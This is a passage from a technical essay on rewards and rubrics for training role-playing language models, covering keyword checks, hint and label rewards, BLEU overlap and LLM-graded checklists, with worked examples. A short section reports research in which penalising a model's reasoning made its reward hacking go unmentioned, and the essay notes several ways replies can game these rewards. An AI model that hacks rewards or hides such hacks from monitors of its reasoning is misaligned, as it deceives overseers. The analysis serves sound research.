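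The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the attribute being measured reliably affects the score. It can make a test too easy for some people, as when a reading test uses a passage they already know, or too hard, as when a history exam demands unusually good reading. Long replies make a keyword check easier to pass, because a reply that recites the whole profile contains the answer to every question about it. The check is harder to pass when the character is terse, evasive or fond of nicknames. If a model plays a chatty tour guide and a secretive smuggler equally well, it will probably score higher as the guide, and a developer comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that it plays smugglers badly.

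What counts as irrelevant depends on the attribute being measured, and Messick warns that people will disagree about it. In his example, skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader mathematical ability. Similarly, tact in the awards case distorts a score for profile knowledge but may be part of what the designer wants to measure for persona consistency.

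Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explain that a score should agree with measures of the same attribute that use very different methods (convergent evidence) and should not agree too closely with measures of different attributes (discriminant evidence). They re-examine a 1936 study of a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. The social subtests had less in common with one another than with intelligence tests in the same format, so the results gave no support for social intelligence as a separate ability.

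Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as a sign of reliability, meaning that the measurement is repeatable, and only agreement between very different methods as a sign of validity. By this standard, the ten-reply validation offers little convergent evidence, since QwQ-32B was on both sides of the comparison. A stronger test would be to have people who know the character read whole conversations, then check whether the models they find most convincing also have the highest keyword scores.

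Discriminant evidence would be easier to collect. A researcher could give several models the same profiles and questions, once with instructions to play the character and once with instructions to answer as an ordinary assistant. A measure of persona consistency should give much lower scores to the ordinary assistant's answers. If the keyword scores hardly change, the check is measuring reading comprehension. That result seems likely for a question such as the singer's home town, because the check looks only for the town's name, whether or not the model is in character.

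Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact string matching for at least some of their scores, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers still consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored by exact matching, generally valid for school mathematics. They ask for more care only when people treat its results as evidence of general logical reasoning. They also advise developers to measure the parts of a composite ability separately. For role-play, that would mean calling the keyword score "profile recall" and reporting it beside separate scores for voice and motive.

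### What keys do well

Keyword checks have advantages over the alternatives for testing narrow facts. *TRACE BENCH* describes rule-based scores for role-play as stable and light on compute, without the random variation that comes from sampling a judge's verdict. An ordinary computer could run every keyword check in Wang and colleagues' main training run almost instantly, whereas a language model judge would have had to read each reply.

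A string search also avoids several known biases of language-model judges. According to *TRACE BENCH*, these judges tend to favour longer answers, certain styles and their own writing, and to merge fluency, theatricality and fidelity to the character into one overall impression. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges can even be made to approve a reply consisting of a single colon, which a search for "Fuzhou" would reject.

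Huang and colleagues measured a precision of over 99% in mathematics, which suggests how good such checks can be at their best, but a search through free conversation may not be as precise. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it uses rules or a model.

Cronbach and Meehl also argue against dismissing a measure just because it looks crude. A thermometer's column of mercury doesn't resemble the feeling of heat, and people first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It then proved more consistent than touch and fitted a theory of heat, and eventually replaced touch as the standard. People could place some of the same trust in a keyword score if it reliably predicted which models readers find convincing as characters, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

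### When a key is enough

A designer can test whether a keyword check is enough by looking for replies it scores wrongly. The designer states exactly what the score should measure, then writes the best reply that omits the keyword and the worst reply that contains it. Someone who knows the character reads both and judges which shows more of that property. If the property is persona consistency, that reader will immediately choose the singer's reply about banyan trees over the reply that says "Fuzhou" in a customer-service voice, which shows that the keyword check is not enough.

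If the property is only knowledge of the profile, a clever designer can still write a counterexample, such as a denial that contains the keyword, so the next step is to count how often the model writes one. The count needs more than ten replies, including many wrong ones. If the check rejects all of 50 wrong replies, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0 to about 7%. If it also accepts all of 50 correct replies, the interval for its false-negative rate is the same. These limits apply to the model that wrote the replies, so the designer has to repeat the count as training changes the model.

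The question "What did I say my daughter's name was?" should pass this test for most characters, because the name has few synonyms and a character seldom has a reason to withhold it. The home-town question should pass for a singer who enjoys talking about her youth, but it fails for one who left Fuzhou after a scandal, even though the question, the city and the key are the same.

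## Scoring hints, labels and overlap with a reference reply

A keyword check works for the opera singer's home town because it can search the reply for the town's name. If a user asks whether she regrets leaving, there is no such keyword, and Wang and colleagues left questions like this out of their training data. Two later methods include open-ended questions. One scores a short quotation that the model takes from the profile before it replies. The other scores labels that the model writes in its reasoning and how closely its reply resembles a reference reply.

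### Quoting the profile first

*VeriRole* comes from the six researchers who made RAIDEN-R1 and one new colleague. Their model writes a hint, then some brief reasoning, then the reply. The hint names its source (the profile, the earlier conversation or the role-playing instructions) and copies the relevant words from it. If a user asks Sherlock Holmes for his address, the ideal hint names the profile and copies "221B Baker Street". If a fashion question would take him out of his role, the hint should come from the instructions and say that he has to stay within his limits. A general reminder to stay in character gets no credit, and the hint should be empty for small talk.

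The training set includes 2,197 questions about profile facts, messages that contradict the profile, and conversation memory. Another 567 cover the limits of the character's knowledge, topic advancement and topic shift. The team added 500 turns of small talk and 737 lateral-thinking puzzles, in which the player must explain a strange situation with a single correct solution.

A program scores each hint against a reference hint:

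hint score = length factor × (½ × embedding similarity + ¼ × ROUGE-1 + ¼ × ROUGE-L)

Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of what the two texts mean. ROUGE-1 measures how many words they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length factor is L/(L + d), where L is the length of the reference hint and d is the difference in length between the two hints. A hint of the right length keeps its full score, and one that is twice as long keeps half. A hint that omits a required source gets zero. If a question needs several sources, the program averages their scores, then rounds the result to the nearest of a few fixed steps.

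The rounding matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If a group contained only two hints, scoring 0.81 and 0.82, they would get advantages of −1 and +1, as if one were good and the other bad. Rounding both scores to 0.8 removes this difference.

The formula rewards accurate copying, which is close to accurate retrieval but not the same. Suppose the model writes "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street". The hint is correct but twice as long as the reference, so it keeps only half its score. "221C Baker Street" has the right length and shares two of its three words with the reference. If both have an embedding similarity of 0.9, the correct hint scores 0.39 and the wrong address 0.78. (This counts length in words and uses the version of ROUGE that balances precision and recall.)

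### What the reply itself can earn

The program adds the hint score to two other rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. For categories with definite answers, the accuracy reward is 1 or 0, based on keyword matching. For the puzzles, Claude 3.5 grades the solution as correct (1), partly correct (0.3) or wrong (0). The format reward is 0.6 for an output with the right structure and 0 for one that breaks it, for example by repeating a section. The maximum is 0.6 so that formatting can't outweigh the other two rewards.

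Questions about limits of knowledge, topic advancement and topic shift get no accuracy reward. A character can change the subject well in many ways, and the team feared that scoring replies against a standard answer would make them formulaic. Omitting the accuracy reward protects variety, but the reward for these questions then doesn't depend on what the reply says.

Even where a keyword check applies, summing the rewards can hide a mismatch between the hint and the answer. A model that correctly quotes "Fuzhou" in its hint and then tells the user "Xiamen" earns 1 for the hint, 0 for accuracy and 0.6 for format. A model that writes a useless hint and then answers "Fuzhou" earns 0, 1 and 0.6. Both total 1.6, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, although only the second tells the user the right city.

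The program therefore checks that the model can find the relevant passage and, for some questions, that the reply contains a key. The designer still has to infer that the character's behaviour reflects the passage.

### Results with and without the hint reward

The training worked well by the team's own measure. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o graded answers to 483 new RAIDEN questions, and the average score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.695 to 0.827. The 14-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.630 to 0.773, and that of Peach-9B, a role-play model, rose from 0.361 to 0.618. The gain on CharacterEval, a separate role-play benchmark, was proportionally much smaller, from 3.330 to 3.482.

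A version trained on the RAIDEN questions alone improved in every category, including the limits of knowledge, where RAIDEN-R1 had lost more than 11 points. That supports the suspicion that the earlier loss came from a training set with almost no questions a character should decline. But the model and the reward had also changed, so this isn't a clean test.

*VeriRole* retrains the 32-billion-parameter model with one reward removed at a time. Without the accuracy reward, the model's average score fell only from 0.827 to 0.806, a difference of about ten questions if each counts equally. Without the hint reward, it fell to 0.660, below the 0.695 the model scored before any training, with an especially large drop in topic advancement.

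Removing the hint reward also changes which questions the model learns from. Open-ended questions have no accuracy reward, so without the hint reward they can earn only the format reward. Once every reply in a group has the right format, all the replies earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The version without a hint reward therefore learned almost entirely from factual questions and puzzles. Some of its poor result may come from this narrower range of questions and not from worse hints, so the comparison doesn't establish that writing good hints makes a good character.

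A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the hint reward on open-ended questions and removing it only from factual ones, where the keyword check still provides a signal. If the factual scores then fell, the hints would be helping the model answer.

The topic-advancement score also favours long replies full of questions. Another model in the study, Qwen3, scored slightly lower on it after training, which the team attributed to the original model's habit of writing such replies. A character who asks a stranger four questions in a row may be advancing the topic, but she is out of character if she is supposed to be aloof.

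### Declaring a focus

Character-R1, which Tang and colleagues proposed as an alternative to keyword matching, has the model state its focus before it replies. The model picks from ten labels and writes a short description for each one it picks. The labels are knowledge, style, worldview, emotion, empathy, engagement, human-likeness, extension (adding details that the profile lacks), memory and safety. When asked about the sea, a model playing the ship's cook might pick "emotion" and describe it as "grief he will not show".

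A program checks whether the label exactly matches a reference label, and gives this a weight of 0.4. It also measures word overlap between the description and a reference description, and between the reply and a reference reply, and gives each a weight of 0.2.

The reference labels come from CharacterBench, the role-play benchmark that supplied the training questions. Each question tests one of ten abilities, and the ten labels correspond to those abilities, so the data was already labelled. A match therefore shows that the model can tell which ability the question was meant to test. A person playing the cook might reasonably attend to his grief, his gruff manner or something the user said earlier, but the program would accept only the benchmark's label.

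It is also unclear how the exact match scores a reply with several labels. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model declares six of the ten labels. If a single hit were enough, six labels picked at random would include the right one 60% of the time. If the whole list had to match, the same six would fail any question with one reference label. The label reward rose early in training and then levelled off, which Tang and colleagues interpret as the model quickly adopting the format, but a model that had learned to list more labels could produce the same curve.

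Character-R1 rescales the rewards before adding them together. It sorts the characters into seven groups with similar profiles and keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each reward in each group. It then subtracts the mean from each new score and divides by the standard deviation. The stated purpose is to stop some characters or rewards from dominating training.

GRPO already cancels each character's mean reward, because all the replies in a GRPO group answer the same question as the same character and GRPO subtracts the group's average. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation therefore mainly changes the balance between rewards. Suppose that, for one group of characters, label scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and reply overlap has one of 0.1. Dividing the weights of 0.4 and 0.2 by these figures gives 0.8 and 2.0. A point of overlap was worth half as much as a point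 for the label before the rescaling, and is worth two and a half times as much after it. The rescaling can therefore make resemblance to the reference matter much more than the published weights suggest.

### Resemblance to a reference reply

The overlap measure Tang and colleagues name is BLEU, which researchers developed to evaluate machine translation. Its simplest version, BLEU-1, is the share of words in a reply that also appear in the reference, with a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference.

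Suppose a user asks the cook whether he misses the sea, and the reference reply is "I miss the sea, but I do not talk about it." Three invented replies would score as follows.

| The cook's reply | Words shared with the reference | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not miss the sea, but I talk about it." | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |
| "I miss the sea a lot, but I do not talk about it much." | 11 of 14 | 0.79 |
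| "Ask the gulls. You want soup or not?" | 2 of 8 | 0.17 |

The last reply is the best role-play because it shows a man who won't talk about the sea, rather than having him explain that he won't. It shares only "the" and "not" with the reference, and the brevity penalty lowers its score from 0.25 to 0.17. The bland copy scores more than four times as high. The reply with the top score means the opposite of the reference, but it uses the same words in a different order, and BLEU-1 ignores order. ROUGE-L, which accounts for order, would still give that reply 0.82.

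Tang and colleagues argue that rewarding overlap gently guides the model towards sensible replies early in training, and that the model's own exploration later keeps it from copying. Their evidence is that the overlap score levelled off at a fairly low value, which they take to mean that the model was departing from imperfect references to portray the character better. But the score would also level off if the model couldn't predict the exact words of a reply it hadn't seen. The reward's influence also doesn't fade by itself, because it favours the replies closest to the reference at every stage of training.

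Overlap did help in practice, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B show. Higher scores are better, and the last two columns show scores for versions trained without one of the rewards.

| CharacterBench dimension | Original model | Character-R1 | Without focus reward | Without reference overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3.938 | 4.444 | 4.225 | 4.244 |
| Fact accuracy | 2.356 | 2.688 | 2.419 | 2.300 |
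| Knowledge boundary | 3.800 | 4.017 | 3.883 | 3.900 |
| Character's own attributes | 4.631 | 4.544 | 4.694 | 4.775 |
| Empathy | 3.097 | 3.072 | 3.147 | 3.185 |
| Human-likeness | 3.120 | 3.030 | 2.965 | 2.845 |
| Engagement | 3.120 | 3.115 | 3.075 | 2.910 |
| Average of all 13 dimensions | 3.726 | 3.832 | 3.777 | 3.774 |

Character-R1 achieved this average with 650 training samples, while the specialised role-play models compared with it were trained on 1,000 to 269,900. The best of those models, Humanish-Roleplay, averaged 3.770. The comparison somewhat favours Character-R1, because its 650 samples came from CharacterBench itself.

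Memory, fact accuracy and knowledge boundary, which are mostly the parts with definite answers, account for 77% of the net gain. When the team removed the overlap reward, fact accuracy dropped below its original level. A likely reason is that a reference reply to a factual question contains the fact, so the overlap reward also works as a loose keyword check.

Four dimensions scored lower under the full method than in the original model. The drops in empathy and engagement were tiny. The score for the character's own attributes also fell. It measures whether the character's traits match the profile, which is close to what persona consistency means, and it was higher than in the original model whenever the team left out the focus reward, the overlap reward or the rescaling. Human-likeness fell from 3.120 to 3.030, although Tang and colleagues list it among the method's strengths. It fell further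 without the overlap reward, so that reward seems to have limited the loss.

The average for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, rose from 3.681 to 3.800, and its score for the character's own attributes rose from 4.606 to 4.950, so the fall on Qwen may be partly chance. Only its engagement score fell, from 3.320 to 2.970. "Engagement" is one of the ten labels, so the model could earn points for declaring it while its replies became less engaging.

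The models also learned something beyond CharacterBench's categories. On SocialBench, which the team used as a set of multiple-choice questions, the average rose from 0.727 to 0.769 for Qwen and from 0.633 to 0.645 for Llama. However, choosing a good reply from a list is easier than writing one.

In one of the paper's showcase replies, the trained model plays Cake, a bitter villain who was once a celebrated product of a fine cake shop. A user asks what kind of cake she used to be, and the model's answer includes the phrase "fresh cream fruit cake". The paper praises the answer for retrieving a specific detail of her backstory. But the reference reply contains that phrase, and neither the profile nor the conversation printed in the paper mentions fresh cream.

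This could be a coincidence, since it is an ordinary kind of cake. It could also mean that the conversation was among the 650 training samples, in which case the overlap reward would have favoured those words. The paper doesn't say whether the team kept its training samples out of the test, so resemblance to the reference is weak evidence that the model has learned its character.

### Does the reply follow the reasoning?

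Both methods depend on a link between what the model writes before its reply and the reply itself. *VeriRole* provides some evidence for this link, but only for accuracy. It reports that outputs with better hints were also more accurate, as judged by GPT-4o. However, easy questions could produce this pattern without the link, because a fact stated plainly in the profile is easy both to quote in a hint and to state in a reply. A fairer comparison would sample many outputs for one question and check whether those with better hints also have better replies.

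A model's reply does not always follow its reasoning. RAIDEN-R1 found the correct figure of 374 awards in its reasoning but did not correct the user's figure of 385 in its reply. Tang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model plays Xiaoming, a young woman who sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City. A user asks why she has no time to travel if her work is so flexible. The model's reasoning includes a plan to encourage the user to continue and to be "understanding and supportive", but its reply is, "I have to take care of my business, it's not that flexible."

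Tang and colleagues praise this reply for its calm, determined tone, which suits a busy woman who has explained herself enough. But the reply offers the user no support and no reason to keep talking. The declared plan also includes "unwilling to explain" and "direct and honest", which conflict, so almost any short answer would have fitted part of it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. They use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

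*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the hacking terms stayed about as frequent, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording.

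Google's run shows that training can change the wording of a model's reasoning without a corresponding change in its behavior, so a rising hint score or label score can't by itself establish that the character has improved. The run doesn't predict that hints and replies will stop matching, because it penalized a model for writing something, while the persona methods reward it. Shortcuts could also still raise the hacking model's task score, whereas a role-playing model gains nothing by ignoring a good hint, and on factual questions the keyword reward favors using one.

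A developer could test whether the reply depends on the hint by editing the hint before the model continues. If the singer's hint is changed from "Fuzhou" to "Xiamen" and she then claims to come from Xiamen, the reply depends on the hint. If she still answers "Fuzhou", the model took the city directly from the profile. For an open-ended question, the developer could swap in a hint from an unrelated part of the instructions and ask readers whether the replies got worse.

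*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that adjusts the weight of individual words in the reply. When a reply does well, the method gives extra weight to words grounded in the character's profile, and when a reply does badly, it reduces the penalty on those words. The paper illustrates the problem with a character called Dr. Selene Orrick, for whom an untrained Qwen model wrote a fluent reply that suited the scene but contained little that was specific to her. Because profile-grounded words gain more from a good reply than they lose from a bad one, the method makes them more likely. It might also teach a character to bring up profile details whatever the user asks, such as a cook who always mentions Lisbon.

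## Checklists and rubrics graded by a language model

A designer can list what the opera singer's reply should do when a user asks if she regrets leaving Fuzhou, even though no keyword shows whether the reply is good. The singer is vain, so she shouldn't admit regret outright. She should stay formal with a stranger, and she shouldn't describe anything that happened in Fuzhou after she left. The designer turns each requirement into a yes-or-no question, and a language-model judge answers it for each reply using the profile and the conversation.

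*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts grading schemes by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic scheme gives one overall grade. An analytic scheme grades a few dimensions separately, such as voice and knowledge. An atomic scheme uses only yes-or-no questions, so the judge decides whether a reply does something, not how well. A question such as whether the reply is formal still requires judgement, but it is a smaller decision than whether the whole reply is in character.

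### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, turn the verdicts into a reward with a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, the rubric is a checklist and the reward is the share of criteria the reply meets.

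With a single criterion, the weight cancels and r = c₁. The formula gives the keyword reward if c₁ is a search for "Fuzhou", and the usual mathematics reward if c₁ compares a number with an answer key. A designer can also have a program decide some criteria and a judge decide the rest.

Gunjal and colleagues divide the rubric score by the total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics. In standard GRPO, this makes no difference if the rubric score is the only reward, because all the replies in a group share one rubric and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant factor. It does matter if the designer adds another reward, such as one for format. The relative weights matter in either case.

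### Rubrics for medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. For each prompt, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or, for common mistakes, Pitfall. For a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the Essential criteria include the correct formula and a safe dose for the first four hours. An explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first is Important.

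The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 replies to each prompt and was trained on them with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. In the baseline, the same judge rated each reply from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than the baseline, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so that gain may partly reflect its biases. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because the science test has an answer key.

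A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts kept out of training helps show where the gain comes from. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
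| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric added almost 8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added about 4 more. A designer of persona rewards would therefore need good material to derive criteria from, and a character profile contains less of it than a worked medical answer.

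Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four generic criteria, such as accuracy and concision, for every prompt. These did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, and the team's explanation is that they missed what each prompt required. "Stays in character" would probably be too generic in the same way.

The wording of a criterion about a mistake has to match the sign of its weight. In the paper's bicarbonate example, the Pitfall item describes a mistake and has a weight of −1, so a reply that makes the mistake loses a point. In a chemistry example, the Pitfall item also has a weight of −1 but describes avoiding a mistake, so the formula would penalize a correct answer. For training, the team gave Pitfall items a positive weight of 0.9, which works only if every item describes avoiding a mistake.

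### Adding up verdicts or asking for one score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced the best results overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

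*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues the opposite. If a judge prefers one story to another overall, training can't credit the right quality, because it's unclear whether originality or style decided the verdict. The paper therefore compares replies on one criterion at a time. Combining separate verdicts into a weighted sum doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO receives only the total, though the separate verdicts still help a developer see why a reply scored well.

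The weights made little difference in medicine. Full rubrics scored 37.2% on the held-out prompts, and rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8%. This 1.6-point gap may be noise, since two of the paper's runs with reference-based rubrics from the same model scored 35.9% and 37.2%. The weights probably mattered little because a better medical answer tends to meet more criteria of every kind. Weights decide the outcome only when one reply does better on some criteria and worse on others, which probably happens more often in role-play.

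Criteria with equal weights can still differ in how much they influence the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the average score the judge gives to replies that meet it, minus the average it gives to replies that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is 1 − p − q, where p and q are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some criteria counted at almost their full weight and others hardly at all.

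Dividing each score by its gain, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the judge's raw confidence as the score, it ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly before the correction and 70.3% after it. With yes-or-no verdicts, the figure was only 31.4%, because many replies tied. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Capping how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two replies worked better.

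### Checklists from replies that fail

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary user requests. A checklist that a model extracts directly from a request tends to repeat the request, so the researchers first had four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, attempt each one. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read the attempts and listed the ways a reply could fail, weighting each from 0 to 100 by importance. These weights make the lists rubrics, despite the name. The team produced lists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

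The researchers wanted each item to be objective, meaning a judge or a program could settle it, and atomic, meaning it covered one thing, because wrongly rewarding a bad reply often harms training more than wrongly rejecting a good one. An item such as "Is she formal and evasive?" covers two things, so the judge has to decide how to grade a reply that is formal but frank. The researchers examined lists for 50 requests by hand and rated those made from attempted replies at 90 for atomicity, against 68 for those extracted directly. Models trained with the lists made from attempted replies also did slightly better on two of three benchmarks, with no real difference on the third.

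The large Qwen model also judged the replies. It scored each reply on each item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 of these scores to reduce noise. Language models are poor at checking some simple properties, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these items, the model also wrote a small program, but only if it was highly confident that code could check the property exactly. The team then averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score.

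The two kinds of check can catch each other's errors. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The program gave 100 to both a good translation and a string of garbled text in several languages, while the judge gave them 95.2 and 0. But averaging the two scores limits the program's effect on the result. If the program correctly gives a reply 0 because a required word is missing and the judge gives it 90, the item still scores 45.

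The researchers sampled two replies to each request and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then used direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. Direct preference optimization trains a model to make the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three benchmarks test how well the model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness.

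| Source of the preferences | IFEval (strict, per prompt) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

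Checklists were the only source that didn't lower any of these scores, although the gain on IFEval was negligible. The paper's title overstates the result on the general benchmarks, where the Skywork reward model did better, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The last row is the best evidence for checklists, because the same judge, also averaging 25 scores but without a checklist, made the model worse on all five benchmarks.

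The method takes a lot of compute. Scoring the replies took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Such an overview can mention everything on a checklist without providing any of it. The researchers then added the same requirement to every list, with the maximum weight of 100: the reply had to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and match the tone to the context. This item combines two requirements, which breaks the team's own rule that criteria should be atomic.

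A role-playing model could make the same mistake by describing its character. "I am too proud to admit regret, and I keep strangers at a distance" mentions everything on the singer's list, but she would never say it. A universal criterion for role-play might be that the character would say the reply aloud to this person.

### Rubrics for a character's thinking and speech

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* rewards role-play using criteria graded by a language model. Before replying, its model reasons first about what is happening in the scene, then about how the character would feel and how much of that feeling to show, and finally about what the character would try to achieve. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1, for format, thinking and reply. A program checks the format, and a judge from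 the Qwen3 family scores the thinking and reply only if the format is perfect.

The judge assesses the thinking on perception of the scene, psychological empathy, logical construction, and consistency between thinking and reply. Under the empathy criteria, a flawed character should keep its blind spots, and under the logic criteria, impulsive or unwise goals are acceptable if they suit the character. The judge assesses the reply on conversational ability, character consistency, interpersonal interaction and narrative progression. It writes an analysis and then gives the thinking and the reply one score each. It is told not to score above 0.6 without compelling evidence on every dimension. Because the dimensions have no fixed weights, the judge decides how much character consistency counts.

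The paper describes the consistency dimension as a test of whether a reply carries out the plan in the thinking, but the printed instructions tell the judge to evaluate only the thinking and ignore the reply. The score therefore measures only whether the thinking is internally consistent. Song and colleagues come closer to testing the link between thinking and reply. In one of the three scores they give each stage of a story, the judge takes the thought from a reference answer as given and decides whether it would lead to the action in the model's reply.

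Narrative progression, like the topic-advancement score in *VeriRole*, works poorly for aloof characters because its criteria favor replies that end with a question, an invitation or some other opening for the user.

The team tested the reward on CoSER, a benchmark in which models act out scenes from novels and a judge scores four qualities. With ordinary GRPO, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.31 to 45.82, but character fidelity fell from 37.42 to 34.45. Fidelity also fell slightly on Qwen3-4B but rose from 30.22 to 35.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. The team's own word-weighting method raised the Qwen2.5-7B average to 47.74 and brought fidelity back to 37.50. The original models replied without the three-stage reasoning, so the reward isn't the only difference between them and the trained models.

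Five doctoral candidates compared the team's method with the untrained models on 20 scenes for each of the three models, and preferred the team's method 70% of the time. They judged replies on the same four dimensions as the reward, so their preference is stronger evidence for the method overall than for character consistency in particular.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMROLE*, started from the errors a role-playing model made. They trained the model on scenes from novels, each paired with memories that the character could plausibly have at that point. GPT-5.5 then compared 20,000 of the model's outputs with reference outputs built around the character's original words, and listed the weaknesses of each. It merged the lists into 12 recurring problems, four each for memory, character and reasoning. One is overlooking a relevant memory, such as an earlier promise that should constrain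 the character. Another is showing warmth towards someone the character currently distrusts.

A frozen copy of the model uses these criteria to write a critique of each new output instead of scoring it, then computes how likely each next word would be given the critique. The model in training learns to match those probabilities without seeing the critique, so it gets guidance on every word, whereas GRPO would give it one score for the whole reply.

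The 32-billion-parameter version scored 64.25 on the team's test, compared with 49.05 for the Qwen3 model it started from. Most of that gain probably comes from parts of the method other than the rubric. When the team removed only the rubric from the 8-billion-parameter version and kept the critiques, its dialogue score fell from 51.7 to 49.4 and its memory score from 54.8 to 50.8.

GPT-5.5 both derived the criteria and graded the test, but two other judges gave the larger model a similar lead over an earlier role-playing model. Twenty human evaluators also rated the larger model at 7.02 out of 10, against 5.21 for the original. A critic that sees the novel's version might still mark a different but equally plausible choice as an error.

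### A rubric for a clockmaker

An invented character shows how much depends on the weights. Ilse, 71, repaired clocks in Graz until a fire destroyed her shop. She blames her partner Anton, who left a stove burning. She is curt and hates talking about her feelings. Anton died last winter, but nobody has told her. A visitor asks where her shop was and whether she has forgiven Anton.

- **Reply A:** "The shop was in Graz. No, I have not forgiven Anton. He left the stove burning, and losing everything was a deeply painful experience that I am still working through."
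- **Reply B:** "Forgive him? He knows where I live. He can come and ask. Have you brought me a clock, or only questions?"

The table shows both replies' scores under two sets of weights. The second set uses the values Gunjal and colleagues gave their labels, and follows their guidance to label critical facts Essential and style Optional.

| Criterion | Equal weight | Weight by label | Reply A | Reply B |
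|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Graz as the shop's location | 1 | 1.0 (Essential) | Yes | No |
| Shows no knowledge of Anton's death | 1 | 1.0 (Essential) | Yes | Yes |
| Is curt | 1 | 0.3 (Optional) | No | Yes |
| Makes clear that she has not forgiven Anton | 1 | 0.7 (Important) | Yes | Yes |
| Does not describe her feelings | 1 | 0.3 (Optional) | No | Yes |
| **Reward with equal weights** | | | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
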